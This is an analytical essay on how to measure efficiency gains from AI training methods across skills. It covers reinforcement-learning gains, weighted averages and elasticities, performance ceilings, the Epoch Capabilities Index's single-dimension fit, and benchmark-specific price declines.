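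Models without post-training already scored close to the best attainable level on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics. Over the whole dataset, the estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison fixes model size but not compute, so longer pretraining may explain part of both increases.

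Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that scores on three of four measures rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. All three focus on mathematics and programming. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but only about a year of its results predate reasoning models.

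Reinforcement learning can improve factual recall if developers reward it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct factual answers given without any reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 21.4% to 34.1% on the Natural Questions test, close to the 34.6% scored by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. If the two models saw the same amount of text in pretraining, the efficiency gain for recall was about tenfold. The same training did not help on SimpleQA, where the smaller model got only about 4% of the answers right.

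The usual focus on mathematics and code may therefore explain some of the small gains in recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall by an average of 0.8%. It concludes that their training had not taught them to reason about facts as well as they could.

The measured gain also depends on how many attempts a test allows. When Yang and colleagues let the original models answer each question 256 times, at least one answer was usually correct, even for facts that only the trained models could give on the first attempt.

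In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in chess. They trained small language models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. This substantially increased the share of puzzles the models solved on the first try. For all but the smallest model, though, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 tries, and more pretraining often raised that share more than reinforcement learning did. So someone who can easily check 16 answers may gain almost nothing from a method that is very useful to someone who needs the first answer to be right.

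None of this gives an annual rate of progress for post-training. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate one. The main figure it knows of is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, which Anthropic published without explanation.

### Two methods and no neutral winner

Suppose method X is a kind of reasoning training with gains of 10 in coding, 10 in mathematics and 1 in creative writing. Method Y is faster software that trains the same network, with a gain of 4 in every skill. A laboratory can adopt only one of them.

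If writing has weight w and the other two skills share the rest, X's geometric average is 10^(1−w), while Y's is 4 whatever the weights. The two are equal when 1 − w = log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.602, so X has the higher average only if the weight on writing is below about 0.40. For example, X's average is 4.64 with equal weights and 3.16 with half the weight on writing.

The threshold also depends on the type of average, and therefore on the elasticity of substitution. The elasticities in the table apply to a single training run that produces all three skills.

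| Average | Elasticity of substitution | X wins if the weight on writing is below |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Geometric | 1 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | Infinite | 0.67 |

If the elasticity is zero, X's gain is only 1, and Y wins as long as writing has any weight. Measuring the two methods more precisely would not settle which is better, because people who agree on all six gains can still disagree about how much writing is worth.

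The ranking under equal weights also depends on how the analyst divides the skills. If writing is split into fiction, letters and editing, and X has a gain of 1 in each, there are five skills in total. X's equally weighted geometric average falls to 10^0.4, or 2.5, and Y ranks higher, although neither method has changed. The ranking is the same under all weights only if one method is at least as good in every skill. For example, a method with gains of 12, 12 and 5 beats Y for anyone who wants more of each skill.

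The ranking of finished models can also depend on which skill is measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, but lower on software engineering, by 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra led by two points on the general index, which is little help to someone choosing a model for software.

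### Gains without a finite value

A new method may reach a level that the old one can't reach with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes for reinforcement learning level off at different scores. Calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision, for instance, raised the estimated ceiling on their mathematics problems from 0.52 to 0.61. They describe each recipe with the curve

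R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. M is the compute that achieves half of the possible improvement, and B determines how steep the curve is. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a score of R:

C = M × ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B).

As R approaches A, the denominator approaches zero and the required compute grows without limit. Suppose the old recipe starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.52 and B = 1. It needs 15M of compute to reach 0.50, 31M to reach 0.51 and 319M to reach 0.519. It never reaches 0.55, so a new recipe that reaches it has an infinite gain there.

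The gain is infinite only for a given model and set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues also found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, so the old recipe might reach 0.55 if the laboratory could apply it to a larger model. Some tasks can't be done with any amount of pretraining. For example, a language model can't browse the web without tools, and Davidson and colleagues say a compute-equivalent gain is not meaningful in such cases.

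One infinite gain makes any arithmetic or geometric average infinite if that skill has any weight. Whether a more careful index survives depends on the elasticity. For a worker who can move time between tasks, the constant-elasticity formula gives G = ((1−s) + s·m^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)), where the faster task used to take a share s of the day and m is its speed-up. As m grows, there are three cases:

1. If ε is below one, m^(ε−1) shrinks to zero, and G approaches (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−ε)), which is finite.
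2. If ε is one, G equals m^s, which grows without limit.
3. If ε is above one, m^(ε−1) grows without limit, and so does G.

The table shows G for a task that used to take 10% of the day.

| Elasticity | m = 10 | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 3.98 | Infinite |
| 2 | 1.90 | 100.9 | 100,001 | Infinite |

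With an elasticity of zero, the worker saves only the 10% of the day that the task used to take, because the other tasks still need as much time as before. A training run can't move compute between skills, so it benefits less. If the skill with the infinite gain has a weight of 10% and the others don't improve, G is 1 at an elasticity of zero and 1.11 at one half. G is still infinite at an elasticity of one or more.

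These results assume that people could already do the task. If nobody could, it took up none of the day, and an elasticity of one or less would imply that people had been producing nothing of value. For a new task, the elasticity must therefore be above one, and the task's share of time afterwards determines the gain. If a new task takes 10% of the day and the elasticity is 2, G is 1/0.9, or 1.11. An infinite speed-up can therefore produce a small overall gain here too, but for the opposite range of elasticities.

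No formula of this kind helps a user with a fixed requirement. If a company needs a model that solves 55% of the problems and the old recipe can't get beyond 52%, the company's G doesn't exist.

### Infinite or only unmeasured?

A defender of the single index could reply that the old method might reach the new level with enough compute, and that nobody has tried. The ceilings are estimates from fitted curves, and Shen and colleagues warn that researchers can't identify a ceiling reliably without very long runs. Most of their runs ended well before the scores levelled off.

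If so, the gain is finite, but the index depends on an extrapolation. In the example above, reaching a score of 0.51 takes 31M of compute if the old recipe's ceiling is 0.52, half as much if the ceiling is 0.53, and twice as much if it is 0.515. If the ceiling is 0.51, no amount of compute is enough. A one-point error in estimating the ceiling can therefore turn a moderate gain into an infinite one.

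Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. That supports extending a curve to twice the compute, but a thousandfold extension is much larger. Epoch AI points out that for very large gains in pretraining, the equivalent run may be impossible because there isn't enough text for it. Developers could generate more text with other models, but this would probably change the curve.

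How much this uncertainty matters depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of one half, a thousandfold gain and an infinite gain on 10% of the day both give a G of 1.23, so an analyst doesn't need to settle which is right. At an elasticity of 2, the size of that gain determines almost the whole index.

### Reporting a range or a short list

The simplest alternative to a single number is a range from the smallest gain to the largest, which is 1 to 10 for method X. For every user who wants more of each skill, G falls within this range. If the old method can't reach the new level in some skill, the range has no upper end, but the lower end is still informative. Davidson and colleagues often published only a lower bound, such as "more than 20". When an enhanced model beats an ordinary one trained with 20 times the compute, the gain is above 20, but the comparison doesn't show how far above.

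Ranges also show how much an average depends on the choice of weights. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives rates for different capability levels. Their median is 16× a year, but their weighted average is about 60×, using weights the author chose by judgement. A reader who saw only one figure would not know that the same data also produced the other.

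But a range can hide that one method is better than another in every skill. A method with gains of 11, 11 and 2 beats X in all three, yet its range of 2 to 11 overlaps almost completely with X's range of 1 to 10. A list of the gains shows the difference, and it can stay short by grouping skills with equal gains, as in "10 in coding and mathematics, 1 in writing" for X.

For reasoning training, I would also list the number of attempts and the extra tokens per answer, since both can change a buyer's decision. When the list doesn't settle which of two methods is better, the publisher can state the weight at which their ranking changes. A buyer choosing between X and Y with a geometric average then only has to decide whether writing deserves more or less than 40% of the weight, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

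Separate scores for different kinds of work can also show patterns that last for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares such scores with a general index and finds that most generations of Claude models have been better at software than expected from their general scores. Readers can also combine the benchmarks into their own index.

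## The Epoch Capabilities Index: does one dimension mean equal gains?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each AI model a single number for its performance on many benchmarks. Anyone who uses it to estimate efficiency gains assumes that a better training method produces the same gain on every benchmark.

The index grew out of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

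Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores about 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more capability points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

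Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using only benchmark scores, so the index itself contains no assumption about how capability depends on compute or release date.

### One number, one multiplier

Ho and colleagues derive efficiency from capability using the linear relation described earlier, C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute. Suppose a new method raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged.

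1. With compute F, the new method reaches a capability of k ln F + b + Δb.
2. The old method reaches the same capability with compute F′, where k ln F′ + b = k ln F + b + Δb.
3. Therefore ln F′ − ln F = Δb/k, and the gain, F′/F, is e^(Δb/k).
4. Two models with the same capability have the same expected score on every benchmark, so this is the gain on all of them.

The yearly gain doesn't depend on the benchmarks' difficulties or slopes. For Meta's LLaMA models, k is 0.18. With that value, b rises by 0.30 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.30/0.18), or about fivefold. Suppose a model has a capability of 1.5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and is tested on two benchmarks with a difficulty of 1.5 and slopes of 1 and 4. It scores 50% on both. A year later, a model with the same compute has a capability of 1.8 and scores 57% on the first benchmark and 77% on the second. The old method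 would need about five times the compute to match either score.

As in the earlier case, where every skill depended only on pretraining loss, the gains are equal because every score depends on C alone, not because of the logarithm. The calculation would therefore produce a single multiplier even for a method that improved only mathematics.

The multiplier also depends heavily on which models Ho and colleagues use to estimate k. Each family in the table contains four models trained with the same recipe.

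| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The published figures are rounded, so the last row doesn't match the formula exactly. A lower k means that compute raises capability less, so better methods account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low k.

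*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI capability, unlike the Celsius scale, don't have units of constant size. This is a serious problem for claims that progress has sped up or slowed down. It matters less for a compute multiplier at a given capability level, because the multiplier doesn't depend on the scale's units.

### How well one dimension fits

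If every method had equal gains, all models would lie on one path through skill space, and a single number would predict their scores well. The index explains an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The capability score also predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85% of the variation. Using a single benchmark in place of the capability score explained a median of 62%.

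Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyzes the scores with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums that capture the remaining variation. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were similar, ranging from 0.30 on GPQA Diamond to 0.19 on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A model with a high value on this component therefore tends to score well across the benchmarks.

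Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar entries in the data. This may make models look more alike than they are. But studies of other collections find an even larger common component:

| Study | Data | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
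| *One Capability or Many?* | Recent frontier models | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The percentages in these three studies, all from 2026, aren't directly comparable because they depend on which tests a researcher includes. Two of the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure, for instance, test mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro.

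Even if one component explains a high share of the variation, that is weak evidence for equal gains, because models differ so much in training compute. Suppose a researcher trains many models with an old method and equally many with a new one, with training compute spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations. The new method multiplies effective compute by 2 in recall and by 10 in mathematics. If we measure each skill by the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute, the spread in training compute adds 3.0 to the variance of both skills. The difference between the methods adds only 0.02 in recall and 0.25 in mathematics. One component then explains 99% of the variation, even though one gain is five times the other.

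### Claude models and human test-takers

Some models' scores differ from what the index predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the test of guessing where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills.

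The second component in Epoch AI's analysis shows the same specialisation. It has positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The statistical evidence for the component is weak, since it was barely larger than components found in random data. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on software and Claude's later scores in separate domains.

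Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tests, so developers can't improve a model at one thing without improving it at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for all of it. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Only the deep world guarantees equal gains, because in the contingent world a developer could spend a year improving coding without improving mathematics. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

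The number of dimensions can also depend on the statistical model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 reasoning tasks and found one factor, or underlying ability, that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Kearns argues that this factor is partly a stand-in for the size of the language model. After adding size to the analysis and replacing straight lines with S-shaped curves, Kearns found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But S-shaped curves without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the shape of the curve seems to explain most of the change. In *One Capability or Many?*, a similar transformation of the scores made the main component larger, so S-shaped curves don't always reveal extra dimensions.

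A single scale fails more clearly when the test-takers include people. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do about as well as chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can produce both rankings. A 2026 extension of the index therefore rates each test-taker on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, and predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-number version.

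The four abilities are hard to identify because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people in every ability, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

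This is good evidence that people and models have different strengths, but weaker evidence about training methods. Every new method could produce equal gains on all these tests even if people had a quite different profile of strengths.

### Compute and methods rising together

Models can stay close to one path even if compute and better methods improve skills in different proportions, because compute has grown while methods have improved. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises recall and mathematics by 10 points each, while two years of better methods raise recall by 4 points and mathematics by 16. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow tenfold in those two years.

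| Model | Training compute | Recall | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of 2024 | 10²⁴ | 50 | 30 |
| Smaller model of 2026 | 10²⁴ | 54 | 46 |
| Largest model of 2026 | 10²⁵ | 64 | 56 |

If both trends are steady, the largest models of every year lie on a straight line, with 26 points of mathematics for every 14 points of recall, so one dimension fits them perfectly. But the two-year gain from better methods is a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, in recall and 10^1.6, or about 40, in mathematics. An index that averages the two skills would give a factor of 10 for both.

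Let u be the list of improvements that one unit of log compute brings to each skill, and v the list that a year of better methods brings. If log compute grows by r each year, the largest models improve by ru + v each year, which is the same direction every year whatever u and v are. But gains are equal only if v is proportional to u. Showing equal gains therefore requires that the new models lie on the path the old recipe would have followed with more compute, not just that all models lie on one path.

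Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty within their single scale. They normally estimate k from model families trained with one recipe, which gives an average of 0.168 and a gain of about sixfold a year. When they used all the models with known compute instead, k rose to 0.22 and the gain fell to 2.7-fold a year. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the second calculation attributes some of the improvement from better methods to compute.

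### Why separate indices don't settle it

One possible remedy is to give each domain its own index and see which rises fastest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes such indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

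A five-point difference on the index can represent roughly a threefold difference in training compute. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to between 0.68 and 0.84 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, depending on the version of Claude. Five points are therefore about 0.2 units, which we can convert to compute using their average k. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index.

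Epoch AI scales all these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics has progressed faster than software over the long run. They can still show that a family of models is unusually strong in a domain, or that one release made a sudden jump.

The benchmark slopes make this hard to avoid because they absorb differences in the rate of progress between skills. In the example above, the average of the two skills rises by 20 points while mathematics rises by 26 and recall by 14. The fit would give the mathematics benchmarks slopes 1.3 times as steep as they would be on the original mathematics scale, and the recall benchmarks slopes 0.7 times as steep as on the original recall scale. Estimating each skill separately with those slopes would show both rising by 20 points.

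Cybersecurity needs a different procedure because the general index includes almost no tests of it. Epoch AI now adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fits them together with the others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) included an earlier version with about fifteen, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which take advantage of software flaws. An index without cybersecurity tests can't measure such progress directly. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

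### Same date or same compute

Two kinds of comparison would separate the effects of compute and better methods. Comparing models with the same recipe and date but different compute shows how compute changes each skill. In the example, the two 2026 models differ by 10 points in both skills. To see how methods change each skill, we can compare models with the same compute but different dates. The two models trained with 10²⁴ operations differ by 4 points in recall and 16 in mathematics. Gains are equal if multiplying compute by a single factor would produce the same improvement as better methods on every benchmark.

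The LLaMA families offer the first comparison, but each has only four models, and Ho and colleagues used them to estimate a single k instead of one for each benchmark. Larger collections of models mix recipes and dates. Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in their six benchmarks, and that only the largest component clearly rose with pretraining compute. This suggests that compute mostly changes skills along one dimension, but it doesn't establish that better methods change them along the same one.

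Part of the common component remains after accounting for model size. When Kearns subtracted the score expected from a model's number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of equal size can still differ in the amount and quality of their training text, so the remaining correlation could come from compute, better methods or both.

Models from the same date may also use different methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own advantages. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period studied, but it accounted for only 3–10% of the differences in performance between models, while developers' own advantages accounted for 14–34%. Comparing a small Claude model with a large GPT model would therefore mix the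 effect of compute with the companies' different priorities, so it is safer to compare models from one developer.

To compare models with similar compute at different dates, Ho and colleagues grouped models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. They measured only a single general capability score, so the comparison tests the overall rate of progress, not whether gains are equal across skills.

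Zhang and colleagues compared individual benchmarks. At a given compute, scores kept rising in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions, but not on the other four tests. This counts against equal gains, because a constant score means a gain near 1. The researchers then tested 2,400 more models with freely available parameters, released up to March 2026. The old limits still held in most cases. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the improvement came mostly from models with high compute, so the gain there seems to have depended on scale.

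This evidence covers only six benchmarks, and its measure of compute leaves out reasoning training and other work after pretraining, which may account for much of the improvement in mathematics. The same comparison is difficult for leading commercial models. Epoch AI notes in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that there is much less compute data for closed models and that it tests small models less often than frontier ones.

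The index could still give forecasts that are right on average when skills improve unequally, provided the differences between skills are unrelated to the overall level, as Lewbel's condition requires. That condition would fail if mathematics stayed ahead of other skills in newer models.

### Falling prices, benchmark by benchmark

Researchers can also compare benchmarks using prices, which are visible even when a company hides its training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates the cost of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens the model used by the lowest token price available at the time. It then relates that cost to the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

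The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | All models | 90% range | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science knowledge and reasoning) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

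Prices fell about 2.2 times as fast for mathematics as for science, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 90% range for their ratio is about 0.7 to 6.7. The software estimate comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no price fall.

For open-weight models, the rates in science and mathematics are almost identical, at 3.2 and 3.3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of every fall in price, but adjusting for it divides each rate by the same factor, about 1.4, so the ratio between benchmarks doesn't change. Open-weight models are a better guide to technical progress because many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.

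That close agreement depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the rates before the hardware adjustment were 1.2 for science and 2.7 for mathematics. The data therefore neither establish nor rule out equal price falls.

How fast prices fell depended more on the level of performance than on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, since a reasoning model can use so many that its answers are expensive even when each token is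 cheap.

These rates describe the cost of using a finished model, so they can differ from gains in training. A small model trained for longer may be cheap to run even if it wasn't cheap to train. Higher spending per answer also contributed more to progress on science questions than in mathematics. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, holding the price constant roughly halved the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, but reduced it by only about 15% on Mock AIME, a mathematics benchmark.
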